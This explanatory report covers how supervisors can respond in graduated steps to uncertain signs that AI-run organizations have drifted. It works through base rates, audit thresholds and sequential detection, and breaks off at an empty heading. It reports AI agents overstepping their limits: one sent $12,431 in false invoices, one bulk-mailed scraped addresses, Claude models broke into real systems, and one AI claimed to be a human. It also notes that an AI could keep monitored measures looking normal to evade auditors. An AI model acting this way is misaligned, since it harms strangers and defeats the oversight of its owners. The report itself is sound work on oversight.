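# Graduated Responses to Uncertain Signs That an AI-Run Organization Has Drifted

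## AI-run organizations, signs of drift and false alarms

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions, such as what to buy, whom to hire and how to answer customers. Humans still own or command it and set its purpose, but most decisions take effect before any human has looked at them. Such an organization drifts when its conduct departs in a lasting way from what the humans entitled to direct it want. The first evidence of drift may be only an odd payment or a change in how often the AI systems ask for approval.

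Noticing drift is the job of a supervisor, meaning anyone with the authority to question, audit, pause or close the organization. For a small firm this is usually the owner, for a larger one the board, and in some industries a public regulator as well. A supervisor who sees a weak sign of drift can ignore it, shut the organization down, or do something in between. But weak signs also appear at organizations where nothing is wrong, and if drift is rare, most of the signs a supervisor sees will come from these organizations.

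### How far AI-run organizations exist

The public examples of AI-run organizations in December 2026 are small, and most are experiments. The simplest form is a team of agents (AI systems that act through software tools without step-by-step instructions) arranged like a company. In *Paperclip AI Review 2026*, Ganglani (2026) tried an open-source app that gives such a team an org chart, goals, budgets and points where work waits for approval, and concluded that a "zero-human" company of this kind still needs a human.

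Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, uses AI agents to run physical stores and cafés. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile by one of the company's investors, gives its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent serves as a "mechanical CEO" and sub-agents handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers.

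These shops may only partly meet the definition. At Andon Market in San Francisco, the agent in charge is Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. But Andon Labs is the legal employer of every worker, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found people still rubber-stamping Luna's decisions. One clerk described almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". By the time of the reporter's visit, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left.

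AI-run businesses have struggled to make a profit outside simulations. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Newer models made the shop profitable in the second phase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though people could still manipulate the AI and it ran into legal problems.

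*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. Three leading models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, payment processing, email and the ability to create sub-agents. The rules barred cold outreach and required easy refunds. All fifteen businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they made twelve sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having spent very little and made no sales. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, by contrast, models run a simulated vending business for a year, and the leading model finishes with about $15,500 on average.

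Those fifteen businesses fit the definition better than Andon Market does, since no human approved their decisions, but they lasted three days. Companies are now preparing larger and longer-lived ones. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, so that others can hand a company over to agents. In July a startup called Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Humans would still sign the acquisition documents, set up banking and file taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Skyfall aims to double the business's revenue in six months. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall previously used the video game RollerCoaster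 Tycoon as a test bed, and that its founders talk of moving on to businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps next year. The July reports describe a plan rather than a completed purchase.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting departure in an organization's conduct from what its owner asked for. Poor results alone do not establish it, since a shop can lose money while following its owner's instructions. A single mistake is not drift, and neither is a change of direction that the owner ordered. An owner who tells an AI-run firm to cheat its customers has committed ordinary misconduct, which calls for the usual legal remedies.

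An AI-run organization can drift without its AI systems forming goals of their own. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. They borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes in how an agent operates as its interactions accumulate. An organization could therefore keep its stated goal but come to pursue it by means its owners would reject.

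Reed and colleagues also argue that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk once AI acts autonomously, because it assumes that people inside the regulated firm could foresee and control what happened. If they are right, supervisors have to act earlier, on weaker evidence, and so will act on more false alarms.

### The closest recorded cases

No supervisor appears to have publicly confirmed that a whole AI-run organization has drifted. The clearest cases on record involve single agents that exceeded their bounds over hours or days.

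Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the test closest to a business setting. The lab gave seven models $300 and an unlocked computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that service providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to send strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and mailed them in bulk. None of the seven models earned any money. The lab voided the invoices and disabled the accounts.

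The definition of drift depends on what the humans want, and the lab's decision to void every invoice leaves little doubt that it did not want what Qwen did. This holds even if Qwen did as it was told, since the instruction set no limits on how to make the money. The case is too small to count as drift of an organization because it involved only one agent, three days, and testers who expected trouble.

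The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. These incidents are good evidence that capable agents can cross a boundary while pursuing an assigned task, but much weaker evidence about organizations, where many agents act for months and where budgets, approvals and outside parties may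 stop an error or compound it.

A slower and milder case occurred at Andon Market. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. A lapse over one rule hardly amounts to drift, and closing the shop over it would have been absurd. But the lapse lasted for months, a supervisor noticed it, and a question was enough to correct it.

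### Indicators

Supervisors usually have to infer drift from indicators, which are measures that are more likely to look abnormal when an organization has drifted than when it has not. Three examples suggest how noisy these indicators are likely to be.

One sign of drift is spending outside the stated purpose. A supervisor can compare payments with the approved budget and count the mismatches. An organization that has drifted will probably spend money on things its owners did not choose, but a healthy one will also have mismatches if it has found a cheaper supplier or put an expense in the wrong category.

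Another possible sign of drift is that agents refer fewer decisions to humans. They may have stopped seeking approval they need, but they may instead have learned from earlier answers, or the owner may have raised the limit below which they can act without asking. A steady rate of referrals can also be misleading. Reed and colleagues point to the risk that people who approve an AI's recommendations stop exercising independent judgment, in which case referrals continue at the usual rate but nobody is really checking them.

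Outsiders' reactions, such as complaints, refund requests and blocked messages, can also be signs of drift. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the email providers' block came before the false invoices, so someone watching for blocks would have had a warning in time to act. But honest firms that send a lot of email also get blocked.

An abnormal reading at an organization that has not drifted is a false alarm. The number of false alarms a supervisor must tolerate depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all organizations that have drifted, regardless of their indicator readings.

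### Why most alarms are false

The numbers in the following example are assumptions. Nobody can estimate the real ones yet because there are no confirmed cases of a drifted organization.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI-run organizations and 10 of them have drifted, a base rate of 1%. An indicator flags 80% of the drifted organizations and 10% of the others. That is 8 organizations that have drifted and 99 that have not, or 107 in all. The chance that a flagged organization has drifted is 8 in 107, or about 7.5%.

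The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*:

P(drift | flag) = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) ≈ 7.5%

The indicator's 80% is the chance that a drifted organization gets flagged, which is easily confused with the chance that a flagged organization has drifted. The supervisor needs the second number. The flag is still informative, because it raises the probability of drift from 1% to 7.5%. Of the 893 organizations without a flag, only 2 have drifted, about 0.2%.

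Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged organization has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Indicator catches every drifted organization | 10 | 99 | 9.2% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% instead of 10% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Base rate of 10% instead of 1% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Base rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

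Raising the catch rate to 100% barely helps, because the 99 false alarms remain, whereas reducing false alarms helps a great deal. The base rate matters just as much and is the assumption with the least evidence. The 80% catch rate may also be optimistic, since an organization whose AI systems can predict what the supervisor measures might keep those measures looking normal.

If a supervisor can only ignore a flag or shut the organization down permanently, shutting down every flagged organization would close 99 sound ones to stop 8 drifted ones, or about twelve wrongful closures for each justified one. Ignoring the flag is therefore better unless a drifted organization would do more than about twelve times as much damage as closing a sound one. Some drifted organizations, such as a military unit with live weapons, might do that much damage, but an ordinary firm usually would not.

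Experience would also discourage the supervisor from investigating. If the supervisor looked into ten of the 107 flagged organizations at random, there would be a 44% chance that all ten were sound. After that, and after facing ten sets of aggrieved owners, the supervisor would have good reason to stop looking. The indicator would then be worthless, because no reading would change what the supervisor does, and the ten drifted organizations would carry on.

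This is the argument for a graduated response, a planned sequence of steps that goes from minor and reversible to drastic and final as the evidence gets stronger. Each step has a trigger, which is an indicator value or an event that starts it. A supervisor might begin with questions, then conduct an enhanced audit (one more thorough than the routine audit), then temporarily pause some or all of the organization's work, and shut the organization down only on the strongest evidence. Older systems work similarly. US bank regulators must take stronger action as a bank's capital falls below successive thresholds, and staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) write to companies asking them to explain or amend their filings.

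An inexpensive first step can sort the flagged organizations before anyone has to close one. Suppose again, purely for illustration, that a second check is as accurate as the first indicator and that their errors are independent. Applied to the 107 flagged organizations, it would flag about 6 of the 8 drifted ones and 10 of the 99 sound ones, and the chance of drift among those flagged twice would be about 39%. Real checks will often do worse, because whatever made the first reading look odd, such as a change of supplier, may also affect the second. Still, a 39% chance of drift could justify a step that the 7.5% chance after one flag could not, provided the check is inexpensive enough to run on a hundred organizations that are mostly sound.

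## Calculating which response a weak signal justifies

Whether a 7.5% chance of drift justifies a response depends on what the response costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose that shutting down any of the 107 flagged organizations costs *C* = $100 million, whether or not it has drifted. This covers lost business, broken contracts and replacing the organization's work. Suppose also that a drifted organization would do *B* = $900 million of damage if the supervisor left it alone, and that a shutdown prevents all of it. These figures, like the rest of the example, are assumptions.

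### The break-even probability

If *p* is the probability of drift, a shutdown is worth, on average and compared with doing nothing:

*pB* − *C*

A shutdown is justified only when *p* exceeds *C*/*B*, which is 100/900, or 11.1%. At 7.5%, a shutdown prevents an expected 67 of damage and costs 100, so the supervisor should not order it.

Comparing justified closures with wrongful ones gives the same answer. Closing a drifted organization prevents 900 of damage and loses 100, a net gain of 800, while closing a sound one loses 100. One justified closure therefore makes up for eight wrongful ones, but about twelve of the flagged organizations are sound for each one that has drifted, so closing them all would do more harm than good.

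*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes the same rule for security analysts deciding whether to investigate or close an alert. The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined losses from a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should investigate any alert with more than a 9.1% chance of being real. In simulations using a public set of network records, simulated analysts who waited for 70% confidence missed more attacks than those who followed this threshold, although both used the same detection software.

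### Adding an audit

Now give the supervisor a third option besides ignoring and shutting down: an enhanced audit that costs *a* = 10. It finds real drift with probability *s* = 0.7, and it wrongly reports drift at a sound organization with probability *f* = 0.02. (This *f* is the audit's error rate, not the indicator's.) The supervisor shuts down every organization where the audit reports drift and leaves the others alone. Compared with doing nothing, the audit is worth:

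*ps*(*B* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*fC* − *a*

The first term is the gain from closing drifted organizations that the audit catches, the second is the loss from closing sound ones by mistake, and the third is the cost of the audit. With the assumed numbers, the audit is worth 562*p* − 12, which is positive once *p* passes 12/562, or 2.1%. Immediate shutdown is worth 900*p* − 100, which exceeds the audit's value once *p* passes 88/338, or 26.0%. So the supervisor should ignore an organization below 2.1%, audit it between 2.1% and 26.0%, and shut it down above 26.0%.

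A flagged organization, at 7.5%, falls in the audit zone. The results for all 107 are as follows.

| Response to the 107 flagged organizations | Damage prevented | Cost of shutdowns | Cost of audits | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut them all down | 7,200 | 10,700 | 0 | −3,500 |
| Audit them all and shut down those with a finding | 5,040 | 758 | 1,070 | 3,212 |

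Ignoring the signal scores zero because it is the baseline for the comparison, but it still lets eight drifted organizations do 7,200 of damage. On average, the audits miss 2.4 of the eight and close two sound organizations.

The audit helps by separating likely cases of drift from unlikely ones. The chance of drift is 74% among organizations with a finding, well above the point where shutdown is the better choice, and 2.4% among those with a clean result. The average across both groups is still 7.5%. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a similar result for an AI agent deciding whether to hand a task to a stronger model. On average, further evidence does not change the agent's estimate of its own success, but it can still improve the decision.

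The indicator is also useful, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are false. Auditing all 1,000 organizations would lose 6,380, because at a base rate of 1% the average audit is a net loss. Auditing only the flagged ones gains 3,212. Unflagged organizations have a 0.2% chance of drift, so the supervisor should leave them alone.

For other inputs, the general formulas are:

Audit rather than ignore when *p* > (*a* + *fC*) / (*s*(*B* − *C*) + *fC*)

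Shut down without an audit when *p* > ((1 − *f*)*C* − *a*) / ((1 − *s*)(*B* − *C*) + (1 − *f*)*C*)

### The same thresholds in medicine

The three zones come from medicine, where a doctor often has to decide about treatment before knowing whether the patient is ill. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of illness. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without further tests. Testing makes sense only between the two. A shutdown resembles a treatment that helps sick patients but harms healthy ones, and an audit resembles a test that is sometimes wrong.

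de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the equations in a review of how doctors decide to treat tuberculosis. When no test is available, the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. In the drift example that is 100/(100 + 800), again 11.1%. Their two thresholds for testing match the audit formulas if the audit is free. A free audit would be the best choice anywhere between 0.4% and 29.0%, and the price of 10 narrows that range to 2.1% to 26.0%. They mention this effect as an exception to the rule: a test that is expensive or harmful may not be worth doing for patients who barely pass the testing threshold.

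Thresholds also fall as the stakes rise. De Rooij and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Boyles and colleagues showed South African clinicians hypothetical HIV patients with possible tuberculosis. The clinicians' choices implied that they would treat a stable inpatient once the probability of tuberculosis reached 79.6%, but an unstable one at 3.4%. With the same test available, testing became worthwhile at 8.2% for the stable patient and 0.08% for the unstable one. Similarly, a supervisor might reasonably ignore a flag at an AI-run bookshop but audit an AI-run military unit over the same signal.

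Doctors' intuitive thresholds for treatment can be much higher than calculated ones. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most physicians said they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In a study from Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Supervisors may well behave the same way, since the owners of a wrongly closed firm will complain loudly and the victims of an undetected drift may never learn what happened. Intuition could also reflect real consequences that the formula leaves out, so a large gap between intuition and calculation is a reason to check the inputs.

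### Looking more than once

Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds cover a single test followed by a decision, but a supervisor can order another audit if the first leaves doubt. The theory for this case began with Abraham Wald's work on sequential testing.

Older statistical tests fixed the number of observations in advance. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test in which the tester decides after each observation whether to take another. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence so far would be under each of two hypotheses, and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. When both error rates are 3% or less, the sequential test needs roughly half the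 observations of the best fixed-length test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis*.

The same article also analyzes a version that assigns a loss to each observation and each kind of error. The best rule is then to keep observing as long as the probability stays between a lower and an upper boundary. This gives a supervisor the same three zones, which are applied again after every audit.

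In the example, an organization with one clean audit still has a 2.4% chance of drift, just above the 2.1% threshold. If a second audit's errors were independent of the first's, auditing the 99 cleared organizations again would add about 156 to the net value. After a second clean result, the probability falls to about 0.75%, and the supervisor should stop. The option of a second audit has a bigger effect at the upper end, where it raises the threshold for immediate shutdown from 26.0% to 47%, because the supervisor can double-check a clean result before relying on it. However, two audits that use the same method will probably miss the same things.

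Wald's theory assumes that the truth stays the same while the tester collects evidence. Drift starts at an unknown moment, so detecting it is a problem of quickest change detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field back to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm at the first measurement outside set limits and ignored earlier ones. E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence over time, which catches small changes sooner. Albert Shiryaev assumed that changes arrive at random at a known rate, and found the rule with the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm. It raises the alarm when the probability that a change has already happened crosses a threshold.

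Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate Shiryaev's method with a series of random numbers whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. Though the shift is invisible on a plot, the method detects it at about the 1,000th observation. Weak evidence can therefore add up to a strong signal, but slowly, and a drifting organization keeps doing damage in the meantime.

These methods use every observation, which is fine for automatic measurements but expensive for audits. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, added a penalty for observations made before the change. Under their rule, the observer skips observations while the probability of a change is below a lower threshold, observes between the thresholds, and declares a change above the upper one. In one set of simulations, this cut observations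 before the change by up to 70% while lengthening the detection delay by 10%. It could save up to 25% with almost no extra delay. It also did much better than skipping observations at random. The rule is not always optimal, but the exceptions they found involve implausibly frequent changes.

The probability of drift rises between observations because drift may begin at any time. If we also assume that 0.1% of sound organizations start to drift each month, an organization at 0.75% after two clean audits would pass 2.1% again in about 14 months if the supervisor learned nothing else about it. Supervisors can use this calculation to schedule routine audits without waiting for a flag.

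Supervisors can usually choose between quick examinations and thorough ones. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) studies an observer with several such options and a limit on how often to use each. Its method starts with the best examination, switches to a less thorough one when the evidence points away from a change, and switches back when the evidence turns or after a set number of less thorough checks. Its worst-case delay in detecting a change exceeds that of always using the best examination by at most a constant.

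All of this assumes that the observer knows what the data will look like after the change, and nobody knows that for drift. Lubenia and Banerjee's follow-up, *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026), assumes only a range of possibilities and plans for the one that is hardest to detect. This can change which examination is best. In their example, a worn video camera might barely register the least visible intruder, while a microphone would still pick up the quietest one, so the microphone ranks higher. A supervisor could likewise rank audits by how well each would detect the least noticeable kind of drift.

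### When an AI agent should ask a human

Agents inside an AI-run organization face a smaller version of the supervisor's choice whenever they decide whether to act or to ask a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule an agent should follow. Asking costs *c*ₗ, the value of the human's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and *c*𝓌 if it is wrong. An agent with probability *p* of being right should therefore ask when *c*ₗ < (1 − *p*)*c*𝓌, that is, when:

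*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*𝓌

If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. More generally, it should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds *c*ₗ/*c*𝓌, which has the same form as the supervisor's *C*/*B*.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected cost. If a wrong action costs four times as much as asking, an agent that overrates its chance of being right by ten percentage points will act when its true chance is only 65%. At that point, the expected cost of acting is 1.4 times the cost of asking.

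They then tested whether eight language models follow the rule, using records of real human decisions about hotel cancellations, loan applications, toxic Wikipedia comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction, saw its own prediction again, and chose whether to act on it or refer the decision to a human. The researchers also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case. They varied this accuracy to find the level at which a model referred half its decisions, and treated that level as the model's implicit threshold.

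The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. By the formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if a mistake were about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano, at 91%, acted as if it were about eleven times as bad. No such ratio can justify a threshold above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. The two GPT-5 models were 38 points apart, and the two Qwen models were 25 points apart.

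The models also misjudged their own accuracy. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy, 80%, was close to the actual 78%, but only because large errors canceled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points in some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 in some toxic-comment cases.

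Telling the small Qwen model that a mistake was four times as bad as asking barely raised the share of its choices that matched the rule, from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length had no effect by itself. Doing both raised the share to 78.8%, and took GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training the small Qwen model on worked examples of the calculation that weighs mistakes against asking brought it to almost 100%, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training. But the trained model still could not judge its own accuracy. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, it made up one that was usually too high, and its score fell to about 84%.

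These were yes-or-no tasks with fixed, known costs, and newer models may behave differently. Shaikh similarly concludes from theory that improving calibration matters more than refining the rule, because the extra cost of an imperfect rule depends on how inaccurate the agent's confidence is. Shaikh also considers a helper who is right with probability *q*. The threshold at the end of a task is then *q* minus the cost ratio, so the agent should ask less often when the helper is less reliable.

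These results also matter to a supervisor who watches how often agents refer decisions to humans. If an AI-run organization replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, referrals would probably drop sharply without any drift. To avoid a false alarm, the supervisor should measure each model's referral rate before the organization starts using it, and reset the normal range after each change of model.

### When the audit stops paying

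Several changes to the example remove the audit's advantage, and the simplest is a higher price. At a 7.5% chance of drift, an audit is worth 40 before its own cost, so the supervisor should not pay more than that. The most an audit can be worth at any probability, compared with the better of ignoring and shutting down, is:

*C*(1 − *C*/*B*)(*s* − *f*)

In the example, an audit is worth at most 60.4. It reaches that value at the 11.1% break-even point, where ignoring the signal and shutting down have the same expected cost. An audit that costs more than 60.4 is never the best choice. The limit is about 60% of the cost of a shutdown, so it falls as an organization shrinks, but the price of an audit does not necessarily fall with it. If closing a shop the size of Andon Market would cost $100,000 and the other ratios stayed the same, an audit at a 7.5% chance of drift would be worth at most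 $40,000.

At the assumed price, the audit is worth doing only if it catches at least 20% of drifted organizations, and an organization that hides its conduct from auditors could push the rate below that. The calculation also assumes that no damage occurs before the audit finishes. If a drifted organization does more than about 64% of its damage before the auditors report, the audit is no longer worth its price, which is one argument for pausing an organization while auditors work.

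A very low base rate has the same effect. If only 0.1% of organizations have drifted, auditing every flagged organization loses 759. Auditing is the best response only when the base rate is between about 0.27% and 4.2%.

Nobody knows the base rate, so the supervisor may be unable to tell which zone a flagged organization falls in. The next table shows the average value of each response per flagged organization at three base rates, each ten times the last.

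| Base rate | Chance of drift after a flag | Ignore | Audit | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0 | −7.5 | −93 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0 | 30 | −33 |
| 10% | 47% | 0 | 252 | 324 |

Each row has a different best response, but a supervisor who has no idea which row is correct can compare the averages. If the three rows are equally likely for a flagged organization, the average chance of drift is 18.4%, and an audit is worth 92, a shutdown 66, and ignoring the signal 0. These figures depend heavily on the 10% row and the weight the supervisor gives it.

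Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, analyze a doctor in this position, who knows that the probability of disease is one of two values but not which. A doctor who does not mind the uncertainty will use the weighted average of the two. One who dislikes it will start testing at a lower probability, and will also start treating without a test at a lower probability, because both steps narrow the range of possible outcomes. If the doctor is instead unsure whether the treatment works, the same dislike is a reason to do nothing. A supervisor may have both doubts at once. Uncertainty about how common drift is would be a reason to act sooner, while uncertainty about whether a shutdown would stop the damage would be a reason to hold back.

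### If nobody knows the inputs

For AI-run organizations, every input to these formulas is a guess. The table below shows how wrong each guess can be before the recommendation changes, varying one input at a time and holding the others at their assumed values.

| Input | Assumed value | Range in which auditing a flagged organization is best | Best response if the true value is ten times lower | Best response if it is ten times higher |
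|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of drift | 1% | 0.27% to 4.2% | Ignore | Shut down |
| Damage from drift, *B* | 900 | about 330 to 3,700 | Ignore | Shut down |
| Cost of a shutdown, *C* | 100 | about 33 to 520 | Shut down | Ignore |
| Cost of an audit, *a* | 10 | up to 40 | Audit | Ignore |
| Chance that an audit finds drift, *s* | 70% | above 20% | Ignore | Impossible |
| Chance that an audit wrongly reports drift, *f* | 2% | below 34% | Audit | Audit |

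The recommendation to audit still holds if the dollar figures or the base rate are off by a factor of three, with one exception. If drift does only a third of the assumed damage, auditing costs slightly more than it saves. Most tenfold errors reverse the recommendation, but it holds if the estimate of the audit's false findings is off by a factor of ten or if the audit costs a tenth as much as expected.

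Some conclusions do not depend on the guesses. The zones stay in the same order for any inputs that sometimes make an audit the best response. Multiplying all three dollar figures by the same number does not change the thresholds, which depend only on the figures' ratios. Errors in the guesses can also offset each other. If drift were ten times rarer and ten times more damaging, as may be roughly true of an AI-run military unit, auditing flagged organizations would still be the best response.

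The advice against shutting down at 7.5% is sensitive to the damage estimate of 900. Without an audit, damage of about 1,340 would justify an immediate shutdown. With an audit available, the damage would have to reach about 3,700. A supervisor who is unsure how much harm drift could do therefore has more reason to prefer an audit to an immediate shutdown.

The supervisor can get a price for an audit before ordering one, and can estimate the cost of a shutdown from the organization's contracts and market value. The base rate and the damage are harder to estimate. If either is ten times lower than assumed, auditing all the flagged organizations wastes between about 760 and 1,320. If either is ten times higher, shutting them all down would have been better, but auditing still achieves nearly 80% of the best result, while ignoring them achieves nothing. The audits also give the supervisor a first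 estimate of how many flagged organizations have drifted.

Varying one input at a time makes the audit look safer than it is. If the base rate and the damage are both half of what the supervisor assumed, auditing the flagged organizations loses about 250. Under the same assumptions, an equally accurate check at a tenth of the cost would still gain about 680. Real checks at that price will be less accurate, but the comparison is a good reason to try something cheaper before a full audit.

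## Starting with questions and closer audits

The easiest way to follow up an odd reading is to ask the organization to explain it. SEC staff question public companies this way by letter year-round. The SEC publishes the letters and replies, so researchers have been able to study what the questions achieve and what burdens they impose.

### How the SEC questions companies

Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports, and the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews a selection of them. Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires some level of review for every reporting company at least once every three years. Before that, reviews had no set interval, according to PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process*. Section 408 also lists reasons to review a company sooner, such as a material restatement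 (a significant correction of published figures), a volatile share price or large size.

Staff also use criteria that they keep secret. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains that publishing them would undermine the selection. Secrecy stops companies from keeping their figures just short of a trigger, while the three-year rule means that a letter does not prove staff suspect anything, since every company is eventually reviewed.

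A review may cover the whole filing, only the financial statements, or a few specific items. The vast majority of reviews end without a letter, according to Deloitte's *On the Radar*. If staff write, they may ask the company to provide more information, amend a document already on file, or change its wording in future filings. Each letter names the staff involved and gives their phone numbers, so a company that does not understand a question can call before answering. Staff usually ask for a reply within ten business days.

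The company answers each comment in writing and amends its filing if necessary. An explanation is often enough, but staff write again if it is not. The company can ask them to reconsider at any point and take its request as far as the Division's director. Once all comments are resolved, staff send a closing letter confirming that the review is complete, and they publish the exchange no sooner than 20 business days later. When publication began in May 2005, the minimum delay was 45 days. The SEC (2011) shortened it to 20 business days starting in January 2012.

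SEC staff have several ways to respond when questions are not enough. If a company's registration statement is too poor to review, they send a letter deferring the review until the company fixes it, as *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018) describes. Larger companies must disclose in their annual reports any material staff comments left unresolved for about six months. Staff can also refer a suspected violation to the Division of Enforcement, which can investigate and sue.

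The SEC warns that a completed review does not guarantee that a company's filings are complete and accurate. A supervisor of AI-run organizations should likewise treat a satisfactory answer as evidence that makes drift less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What the letters achieve

Most exchanges are short. According to Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*, reviews from 2019 to 2023 took an average of about 48 days from the first letter to the closing one, and 77% finished within 60 days. Staff sent about 1.4 letters per review, and over 90% of reviews needed only one or two. In 2023 the averages rose to 54 days and 1.5 letters. Deloitte suggests this may be because staff were asking more about emerging issues.

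Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, found that about 17% of the cases they studied led to an immediate amendment. In the rest, the company explained itself or agreed to do something differently in future. An amendment is often less serious than a restatement, since it may only add a missing explanation. They also found that after cases closed, share prices responded more strongly to earnings announcements, and trading costs showed less sign that some investors knew more than others. Both changes suggest that the companies' reports had become more informative.

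The letters also seem to affect companies that never receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* that companies without a letter changed their risk descriptions more the following year if staff had commented on the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. Publishing questions could have an even wider effect among AI-run organizations, because many of them may run on the same model and share its faults. But it would also show any organization that wanted to hide something what supervisors look for.

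Staff do not choose companies at random, and they seem to find the weaker ones. In *Reviewing the SEC's Review Process*, Cassell, Dreher and Myers (2013) found that companies were more likely to receive a letter about their annual report if they had low profits, complex operations, a small audit firm or weak governance. These companies also tended to receive more comments and to find them more costly to resolve. But companies that staff pick because something looks wrong might have improved anyway, so the studies of amendments and market reactions cannot show how much the letters contributed.

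The correspondence can also help predict trouble. Ryans (2021), in *Textual classification of SEC comment letters*, trained a simple text classifier and found that the wording of the letters helped predict which companies would later have restatements or write-downs (reductions in the stated value of a company's assets). So even a letter that leads to no amendment can be useful later. A supervisor who saved every question and answer, along with the outcome, could learn which replies tend to come before trouble.

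### What the letters cost

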